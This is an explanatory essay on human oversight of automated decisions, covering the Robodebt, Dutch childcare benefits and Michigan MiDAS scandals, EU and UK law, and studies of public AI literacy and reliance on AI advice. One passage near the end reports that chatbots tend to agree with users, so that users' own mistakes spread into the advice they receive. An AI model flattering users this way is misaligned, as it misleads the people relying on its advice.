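Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, explained how it worked in an overview reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officials had long compared the income people reported with what their employers told the tax office. Before Robodebt, they picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, read each one, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the government set out to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, using as little staff time as it could. People had to explain any mismatch online. If they didn't, or if they confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period and billed them for any benefit they would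 not have been due on that average income.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so using average income can give the wrong answer for anyone with irregular work. A hypothetical benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, correctly reports no income and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year without exact dates, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income the benefit would have been A$50. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, for someone who owes nothing.

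The Robodebt calculation needs only division. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission describing "a system of business rules", with no machine learning.

The scheme depended on recipients to correct the average, and many never had a real chance to do so. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The benefits website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. Those who logged in and confirmed their annual income got no warning that the system would average it. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online process, or 99,404, had debts based on averaging.

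The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU institutions' use of personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many staff who were supposed to check debt notices approved them without proper review because managers set volume targets. Slower checking would not have helped much by itself, because a reviewer who saw only the annual income figure had the same information as the system and needed a payslip to find the error.

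Some people did find the flaw. The welfare department's own lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, but the cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. In December 2016 the council that represents welfare charities explained the flaw to the minister, and newspapers began to report many wrong debts. Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled a number of debts because an average alone cannot prove what someone earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so few outsiders heard of them. After officials gave it a misleading account, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate. Averaging ended only in November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the government's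 senior legal adviser had told it that its position was wrong.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised false debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 of them and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The payments are due by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

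### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A rule about repayment caused much of the harm, although the case also involved machine learning and often appears in lists of harm by algorithms.

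*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, calls this rule "all or nothing". Suppose a year's childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €9,000, and a parent pays only €900 of the remaining €1,000. The tax office would decide that the parent had no right to any allowance and demand back the full €9,000, 90 times the shortfall. If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, the parent could not get a personal payment plan and had to repay in 24 monthly instalments, €375 each in this example. Some parents risked losing a car or a home. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the benefits office had to run like a machine.

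Earlier in the process, the tax office used a machine-learning model, trained on correct and incorrect applications, to pick out risky ones for staff to check. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that using this indicator was unnecessary and discriminatory.

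Officials may have discriminated at least as much as the model. According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the odds of being selected by the model in 2014 were 8.4 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others. For the anti-fraud team's investigations, the ratio was 16.1. That team looked for organised fraud around childcare providers, and officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents before examining them individually. These ratios do not account for other differences, such as income, but they give little reason to think that people would have made the selection more fairly.

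Throughout, a person checked the applications that the model selected. These reviewers worked for an office that received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. Parents could not easily correct the reviewers' mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how officials asked parents for more evidence but consistently refused to tell them what was wrong or missing. Judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and the inquiry found that they had applied the legislation more harshly than its text required.

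The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the treatment of 232 families in August 2017. That year, two people separately tipped off the data protection authority about the use of nationality. The tax office denied using it, then admitted in April 2019 that its answer had been wrong or incomplete. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for many of the parents, pursued the matter together with a few members of parliament and journalists from Trouw and RTL Nieuws. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and resigned over the affair in January 2021. The data protection authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

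### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' records with those of employers. When the records differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many of these went to online accounts that people no longer checked. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could be judged to have committed fraud without any member of staff looking at the case. In some cases the system also spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment, so someone accused of taking $1,000 by fraud faced a bill of $5,000 plus interest.

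The agency later rechecked its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in IEEE Spectrum in 2018:

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together that is about 44,000 false findings. Staff may have halved the error rate, or they may have handled cases where fraud was more common, since cases were not assigned at random. More than four in ten of the findings involving staff were still wrong.

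Lawyers for claimants, some at a University of Michigan law clinic, noticed the pattern. A trade union and several claimants sued in 2015, and the state's auditor criticised the system the following year. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, and that Palantir denies there is any evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon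 had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approved the strike dismissed a warning, had no time to read it or never received it.

### What the law requires

The EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that national law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

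The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an employer or agency can ask someone to click "approve". European regulators have said that such token approval doesn't count. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore can't escape Article 22 just because someone at the bank signs the refusal. The court did not specify how strong the influence must be, though the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

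Article 22 may not have protected the Dutch parents, because the risk model only chose whom officials would check. The data protection authority set out to examine possible breaches of Article 22, but the breaches in its summary all concern the use of nationality. A discriminatory model can be unlawful even if people review its output.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into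 Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, which divided a person's annual income by the number of fortnights in a year, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Act also excludes military systems.

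Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people, let them respond and offer human review to anyone who asks. The stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which should make token approval harder to defend. But review helps only people who ask for it, and if they behaved like those in the Robodebt pilots, about 60 per cent would never get in touch.

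### Making intervention real

The EDPS report lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. In May 2026 the EDPS followed the report with a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. The table matches each condition with some of the checklist's measures and a case where that condition was missing.

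| Condition | Measures in the checklist | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A way to intervene | Override controls within easy reach, and authority to halt the whole system | Australian tribunal members could cancel one debt but could not stop the averaging |
| Information | Plain-language reasons for each decision | Robodebt notices did not explain how officials had calculated the debt |
| Freedom to disagree | A maximum workload per shift, and no reprisals for halting the system | Polish job advisers could override a profiling system, but had heavy workloads and, in some offices, managers who discouraged it |
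| The right aims | Targets for catching errors | Managers rewarded Robodebt staff for volume |

The last condition is easy to overlook, but more time or a better screen is unlikely to help reviewers who put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, as some of the 1,400 hiring and lending professionals did.

The checklist also proposes planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. The number of overrides alone is hard to interpret, because a reviewer who approves 99 of 100 decisions may have an excellent system or may not be reading the files. If an office plants 20 errors and the reviewer catches four, it has reason to suspect that the reviewer isn't reading the files. The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human correction is not ready for use. These are sensible suggestions for self-assessment, but researchers have tested few of them in working offices.

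### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that better conditions will not fix most of these rules, because they assume an ability that people mostly lack. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by appointing a nominal reviewer. Fourteen relied on human discretion, though officials often use it to replace good recommendations with worse decisions. Seven required "meaningful" oversight, but none defined it clearly enough to tell whether an office had achieved it.

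Green cites research on automation bias and on judges' harmful overrides of algorithms. He also cites a study of London police officers, who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Most of the bail judges in a later study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm, which partly supports him. But Allegheny County's child protection screeners caught many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and the Swedish breast-screening trial has since shown that people and software can divide work well. Oversight can work under the right conditions, but legislators cannot assume that an office will provide them.

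His second objection is that the promise of human review makes a poor algorithm easier to adopt. Allegheny County answered worries about its risk score by pointing to its staff's discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges could decide how much weight to give them. In each case, human review helped to justify the software, though there was little evidence that the review worked.

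The reviewer may then take the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme. Federal investigators criticised both the driver's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had plainly neglected her job, but Bainbridge had called that kind of monitoring impossible to sustain in 1983.

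In the welfare cases, claimants bore more of the blame than staff did. Robodebt required recipients to disprove the department's figure, and Dutch law made parents responsible for every detail of a complicated application. Elish wrote about operators, but governments can also shift responsibility onto the people a system harms.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than leaving decisions to algorithms. Under his proposal, an agency must first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that any human review improves the results. The public must then be able to examine this justification, and a democratic process must approve the algorithm before the agency uses it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made similar but milder recommendations. It wanted departments to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could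 examine them, and the government to consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

This would have had a good chance of stopping Robodebt, which survived because officials left income averaging out of the cabinet proposal. An honest justification would have shown that the department's own lawyers doubted its legality. The same safeguard might have done little for Dutch parents, because democratic approval offers weak protection when the voters' representatives want the harsh policy. Parliament had openly passed the law without a hardship clause, and the later inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) found that members of parliament and journalists had pushed for tougher action on fraud.

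### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it improves decisions, but a person may be owed a hearing even if it does not make the decision more accurate. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits, partly because many could not put their case well in writing. The philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that treating someone as an individual requires a human to judge whether the rule fits that person's circumstances, because a statistical model can only group them with similar cases. Someone who can demand reasons from a named official and appeal to another also has a way to hold the state to account.

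People also seem to value being heard for its own sake. In an experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990, students thought a work target was fairer if they could give their opinion before the experimenter set it. But even those who spoke only after the decision, when they could no longer change it, thought the target was fairer than did those who never got to speak. This supports giving people a hearing, but it also means an agency could use a hearing to make a wrong decision more acceptable without correcting it.

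The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that these values justify a general right to a human decision. People give bad reasons too, and their real motives can be as hard to inspect as a model. He thinks people would often gain more from a right to a decision by a well-tested machine. His argument is persuasive where the only aim is a correct forecast, but less so for the Dutch parents. They complained that the penalty was out of all proportion to the mistake, which no test of predictive accuracy would have revealed.

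Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because he defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, while the values of hearing and appeal mostly require an independent person who can listen to the claimant afterwards and question the rule itself. The three scandals support that distinction. Routine checks inside the agencies failed, as Green would predict, while tribunal members, lawyers and journalists who heard from claimants helped to expose the errors. Independence alone was not enough, since the Australian Ombudsman and the Dutch courts also looked at the evidence and let the schemes continue. Finding the error was not enough either when an agency could treat each successful appeal as an isolated mistake.

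Inquiries like these cannot show how often oversight fails. Suppose 100 agencies plan faulty systems, reviewers stop 95 of them, and five become scandals. Inquiries into those five will find that review failed every time. They would find the same if reviewers had stopped none of the other 95 and nobody had yet noticed the harm. Michigan's figures are more useful because the agency reviewed its fraud findings as a whole, not only the contested ones. An audit body of the kind the Royal Commission suggested could do this routinely by checking a random sample of decisions from many agencies against payslips and other original records.

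## Surveys and teaching trials: what the public knows about the limits of algorithms

When nobody audits an agency's decisions, errors are usually found only if someone objects, and people are more likely to object if they know how algorithms go wrong. The mathematician Hannah Fry made an early popular case for public understanding in *Hello World* (2018). She argued that algorithms reflect biases in their design and data, and that people should question them as they would question anyone with power over their lives.

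This argument applies to people in three positions. Someone who uses a machine's advice needs to know when to distrust it. Someone who applies for a loan or a benefit needs to know that an algorithm may have influenced the decision, and how to appeal it. Voters need to judge which decisions algorithms should make. An office worker who catches a chatbot's mistakes every day may not know that a program scores mortgage applications.

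### What people have heard of

In October and November 2024 two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked 3,513 UK residents about eight specific uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) gives the results, including these:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
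| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |

Only 18 per cent of respondents had heard of AI that assesses benefit claims, yet 59 per cent were concerned about it, so most of those concerned must have formed their opinion during the survey. Awareness of AI in loan decisions was also low, at 24 per cent. Neither figure had risen much since the previous survey in 2022–23. These were the two uses people knew least about, and they might one day need to appeal against decisions made with either. Far more people had heard of police facial recognition, but they did not necessarily know how often it picks out the wrong person.

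The British survey did not cover hiring. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022 and found that 61 per cent had heard nothing at all about employers using AI to hire people. That share has probably fallen since.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, from February 2026. In it, 96 per cent said they had heard or read at least a little about AI. The share who said "a lot" rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent, though Pew had changed the introduction to the question in the meantime. When asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten people named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Many people who have heard a lot about AI may therefore have heard mostly about chatbots, and little about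 programs that sort job applications.

### What people think they know

Asking people how well they understand AI is a poor way to find out. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies in which German-speaking adults rated their own knowledge and also took a test. Across 2,765 people the correlation between the two was 0.055, so self-ratings accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in test scores. Two different tests of AI knowledge correlated at nearly 0.6, so the tests seem to measure something real. The evidence is narrow, however, because all three studies come from one research programme. The largest also reports a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other.

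In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also found low correlations among 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers. Some overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. Experience with AI may also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with higher AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. But that study measured literacy by self-rating, so it may only have found that people who think highly of their AI literacy also think highly of their performance.

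National knowledge tests are rarer than opinion polls and cover only small parts of the subject. IT-Online reports that in a Pew quiz from May 2023, 32 per cent of American adults knew how large language models produce their answers and 42 per cent knew what a deepfake is. In April 2026 YouGov found that 34 per cent of Americans, and 41 per cent of daily AI users, could identify the term "LLM". The YouGov question mostly tests vocabulary, so someone can fail it and still be good at spotting a chatbot's mistakes. Verí found no established test of whether a person can supervise an AI agent, for example by limiting its permissions or checking that it did the work it reports.

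People's behaviour may be more informative. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG published a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Around two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that only 15 per cent of Americans always check AI answers against another source.

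These habits exist alongside widespread suspicion. SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* reports that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. General wariness doesn't seem to make people check particular answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had fact-checking tools while they used a chatbot. Some always checked its answers and others never did. A warmer tone made people more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers.

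### Whether teaching improves judgement

Such teaching aims for what researchers call appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A course therefore works if it widens the gap between how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. If both rates fall by the same amount, the course has only lowered trust.

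In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school pupils to read one of two texts. One described ChatGPT in general terms. The other, which pupils spent about four minutes reading, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. Both groups then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematical puzzles and decided whether to use each answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

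*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson, a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 learned why language models go wrong and practised judging and improving the models' answers. Two days later, these pupils and others from the same school solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of the suggestions left out important details.

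| Trial and group | Accepted good suggestions | Accepted bad suggestions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, general text | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Estonia, text on how ChatGPT fails | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| France, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
| France, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |

The Estonian text made pupils reject more of ChatGPT's correct answers without clearly reducing their use of wrong ones, so it seems to have lowered trust without improving judgement. The French workshop looks better, although the difference in the gap could be due to chance. Pupils who attended were significantly better at using the quality of the question to judge whether the chatbot's answer was correct. When they used a poor question, they asked a follow-up 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others.

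Neither trial is conclusive. The Estonian one was tiny. The French school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and Clerc and colleagues left out 27 pupils who attended it but missed the test. The 116 who remained may have been keener, and nobody tested them again later.

The Estonian results also show that pupils who spot a mistake often fail to correct it. Pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times, or 32 per cent. Guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25 per cent. A pupil who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes but doesn't know the mathematics gains little from doubting it.

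Other trials have both raised and lowered trust. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* cites another 2023 experiment, in which people who read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. This probably helped them, because the AI was better than they were on average, but the same lesson could harm people using a worse system. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments in which an AI's advice on classifying images got worse over time. Warning people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

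Users can't tell from a single error rate which answers are wrong. If a user who is right 80 per cent of the time knows only that a program is right 90 per cent of the time, the best policy is to follow the program every time, including when it is wrong. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy showed people how confident a model was in each case. This helped people adjust their trust from case to case but did not make their decisions more accurate, perhaps because they had little information that the model lacked. A description of where a system fails may be more useful. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found in 2021 that a short text about a model's poorer performance on unfamiliar data made people rely on the model less when it was wrong.

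This kind of research can easily produce misleading gains. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right in 75 per cent of trials. Adding detail and explanations raised the share of trials in which they correctly followed or rejected the advice from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, still below the 75 per cent they would have scored by following every recommendation. People given more detail did better because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

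General suspicion also becomes a worse strategy as systems improve. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 10 are wrong, a user who rejects half of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones will reject five wrong answers and about 50 right ones. If the user only looks up the rejected answers, they waste some time. If they replace those answers with their own, they will probably do more harm than good.

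Users can also cause the errors they then have to detect. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that people's mistakes spread into the advice they received. Teaching people about AI and how to write prompts made the chatbot less likely to repeat their wrong rankings, but some of their errors still affected its advice. The researchers concluded that developers also need to change the systems.

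Together, the trials give modest support to teaching that includes practice on realistic errors, and little support to general warnings. Most measured the effect within a few days, on tasks with a known right answer.

### Trust in the person who checks

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reviews studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI in high-stakes decisions if a person was involved. People tend to assume that a person can consider individual circumstances, explain the decision and take responsibility for it, and that a person may be easier to persuade.

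In-Mind gives the example of a hospital where a program diagnoses 90 per cent of cases correctly and doctors diagnose 80 per cent correctly. Patients may prefer this hospital if its doctors review the program's diagnoses. But suppose the doctors change 10 diagnoses in every 100, correcting four errors and replacing six correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 90 to 88 per cent, while patients trust the result more. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people likewise preferred predictions they could adjust, and their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

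Human involvement doesn't always reassure people about AI. In a 2024 study by Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde, participants rated medical advice as less reliable if they believed AI had helped to produce it, even when they believed a doctor had also been involved. People may prefer a doctor who works without AI to one who checks its output.

Green warned, with agencies and courts in mind, that the promise of review makes a poor algorithm easier to adopt. The promise can also discourage appeals, because people have less reason to appeal a refusal if they believe an official has already checked it. TechRound reports that in workshops on a British AI tool for social care, support rose as people learned how the system worked and how reviews took place. By the end, 74 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks. That confidence is reasonable only if the reviews catch mistakes.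 An agency could let people judge this by publishing how many decisions each reviewer handles, how many they change and how often the changes are right.

### A training duty and public registers

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that develop or use AI to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent" a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The EU changed this duty in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to make the duty voluntary, while the European Parliament wanted something more prescriptive. Under the compromise, in force since 27 July 2026, organisations must take measures to support the development of AI literacy. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular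 level.

An employer could probably meet this duty with a course even if staff later forgot what it taught. But the change is smaller than it seems, because the original version required only best efforts and no test of the results. A text like the one used in the Estonian trial might have satisfied either version. The duty also covers only staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, so it does not directly help applicants or voters.

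Algorithm registers are websites, meant for a wider audience, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held only 33 records in January 2025. The Netherlands opened its register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits affair. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5 per cent of them in the register. Coverage may have improved since then.

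There is little evidence that people facing a decision consult either register. Even a complete register would describe how a tool works in general, without showing refused applicants whether it affected their case. Applicants would also have to suspect that an algorithm was involved before looking it up, and in Britain 82 per cent of people had never heard of algorithms that assess benefit claims. A sentence in the refusal letter disclosing the algorithm's use, with instructions for appealing, would reach applicants when they need it.

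### Understanding, testing and complaint

One objection to relying on public understanding is that it leaves individuals to do a regulator's job. Teaching cannot give a rejected applicant access to the other decisions that might reveal discrimination, or the power to make an agency correct them. The British public seems to want more than information. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, 65 per cent said the same of procedures for appealing AI decisions, and 61 per cent of information about how AI had made a decision about them.

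Defenders of public understanding can reply that appeals, and much enforcement, begin when someone notices a problem and complains, as happened in the three welfare scandals. This can work even if only some people understand the system. Suppose each person wronged by a system has a 1 per cent chance of recognising the error and complaining. A scheme that sends 400,000 false debts would produce about 4,000 complaints, which should be enough to reveal a pattern if anyone counts them. But at the same rate, an employer whose software wrongly rejects 60 applicants has a 55 per cent chance of receiving no complaints.

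Complaints therefore work reasonably well for finding faults in very large systems, but they often miss faults in small ones, which need testing before use. Raising the chance of a complaint from 1 to 5 per cent would cut the employer's chance of receiving no complaints to about 5 per cent. Welfare advisers, union representatives and lawyers might be the best people to teach first, because they see many cases and can notice when the same error recurs.
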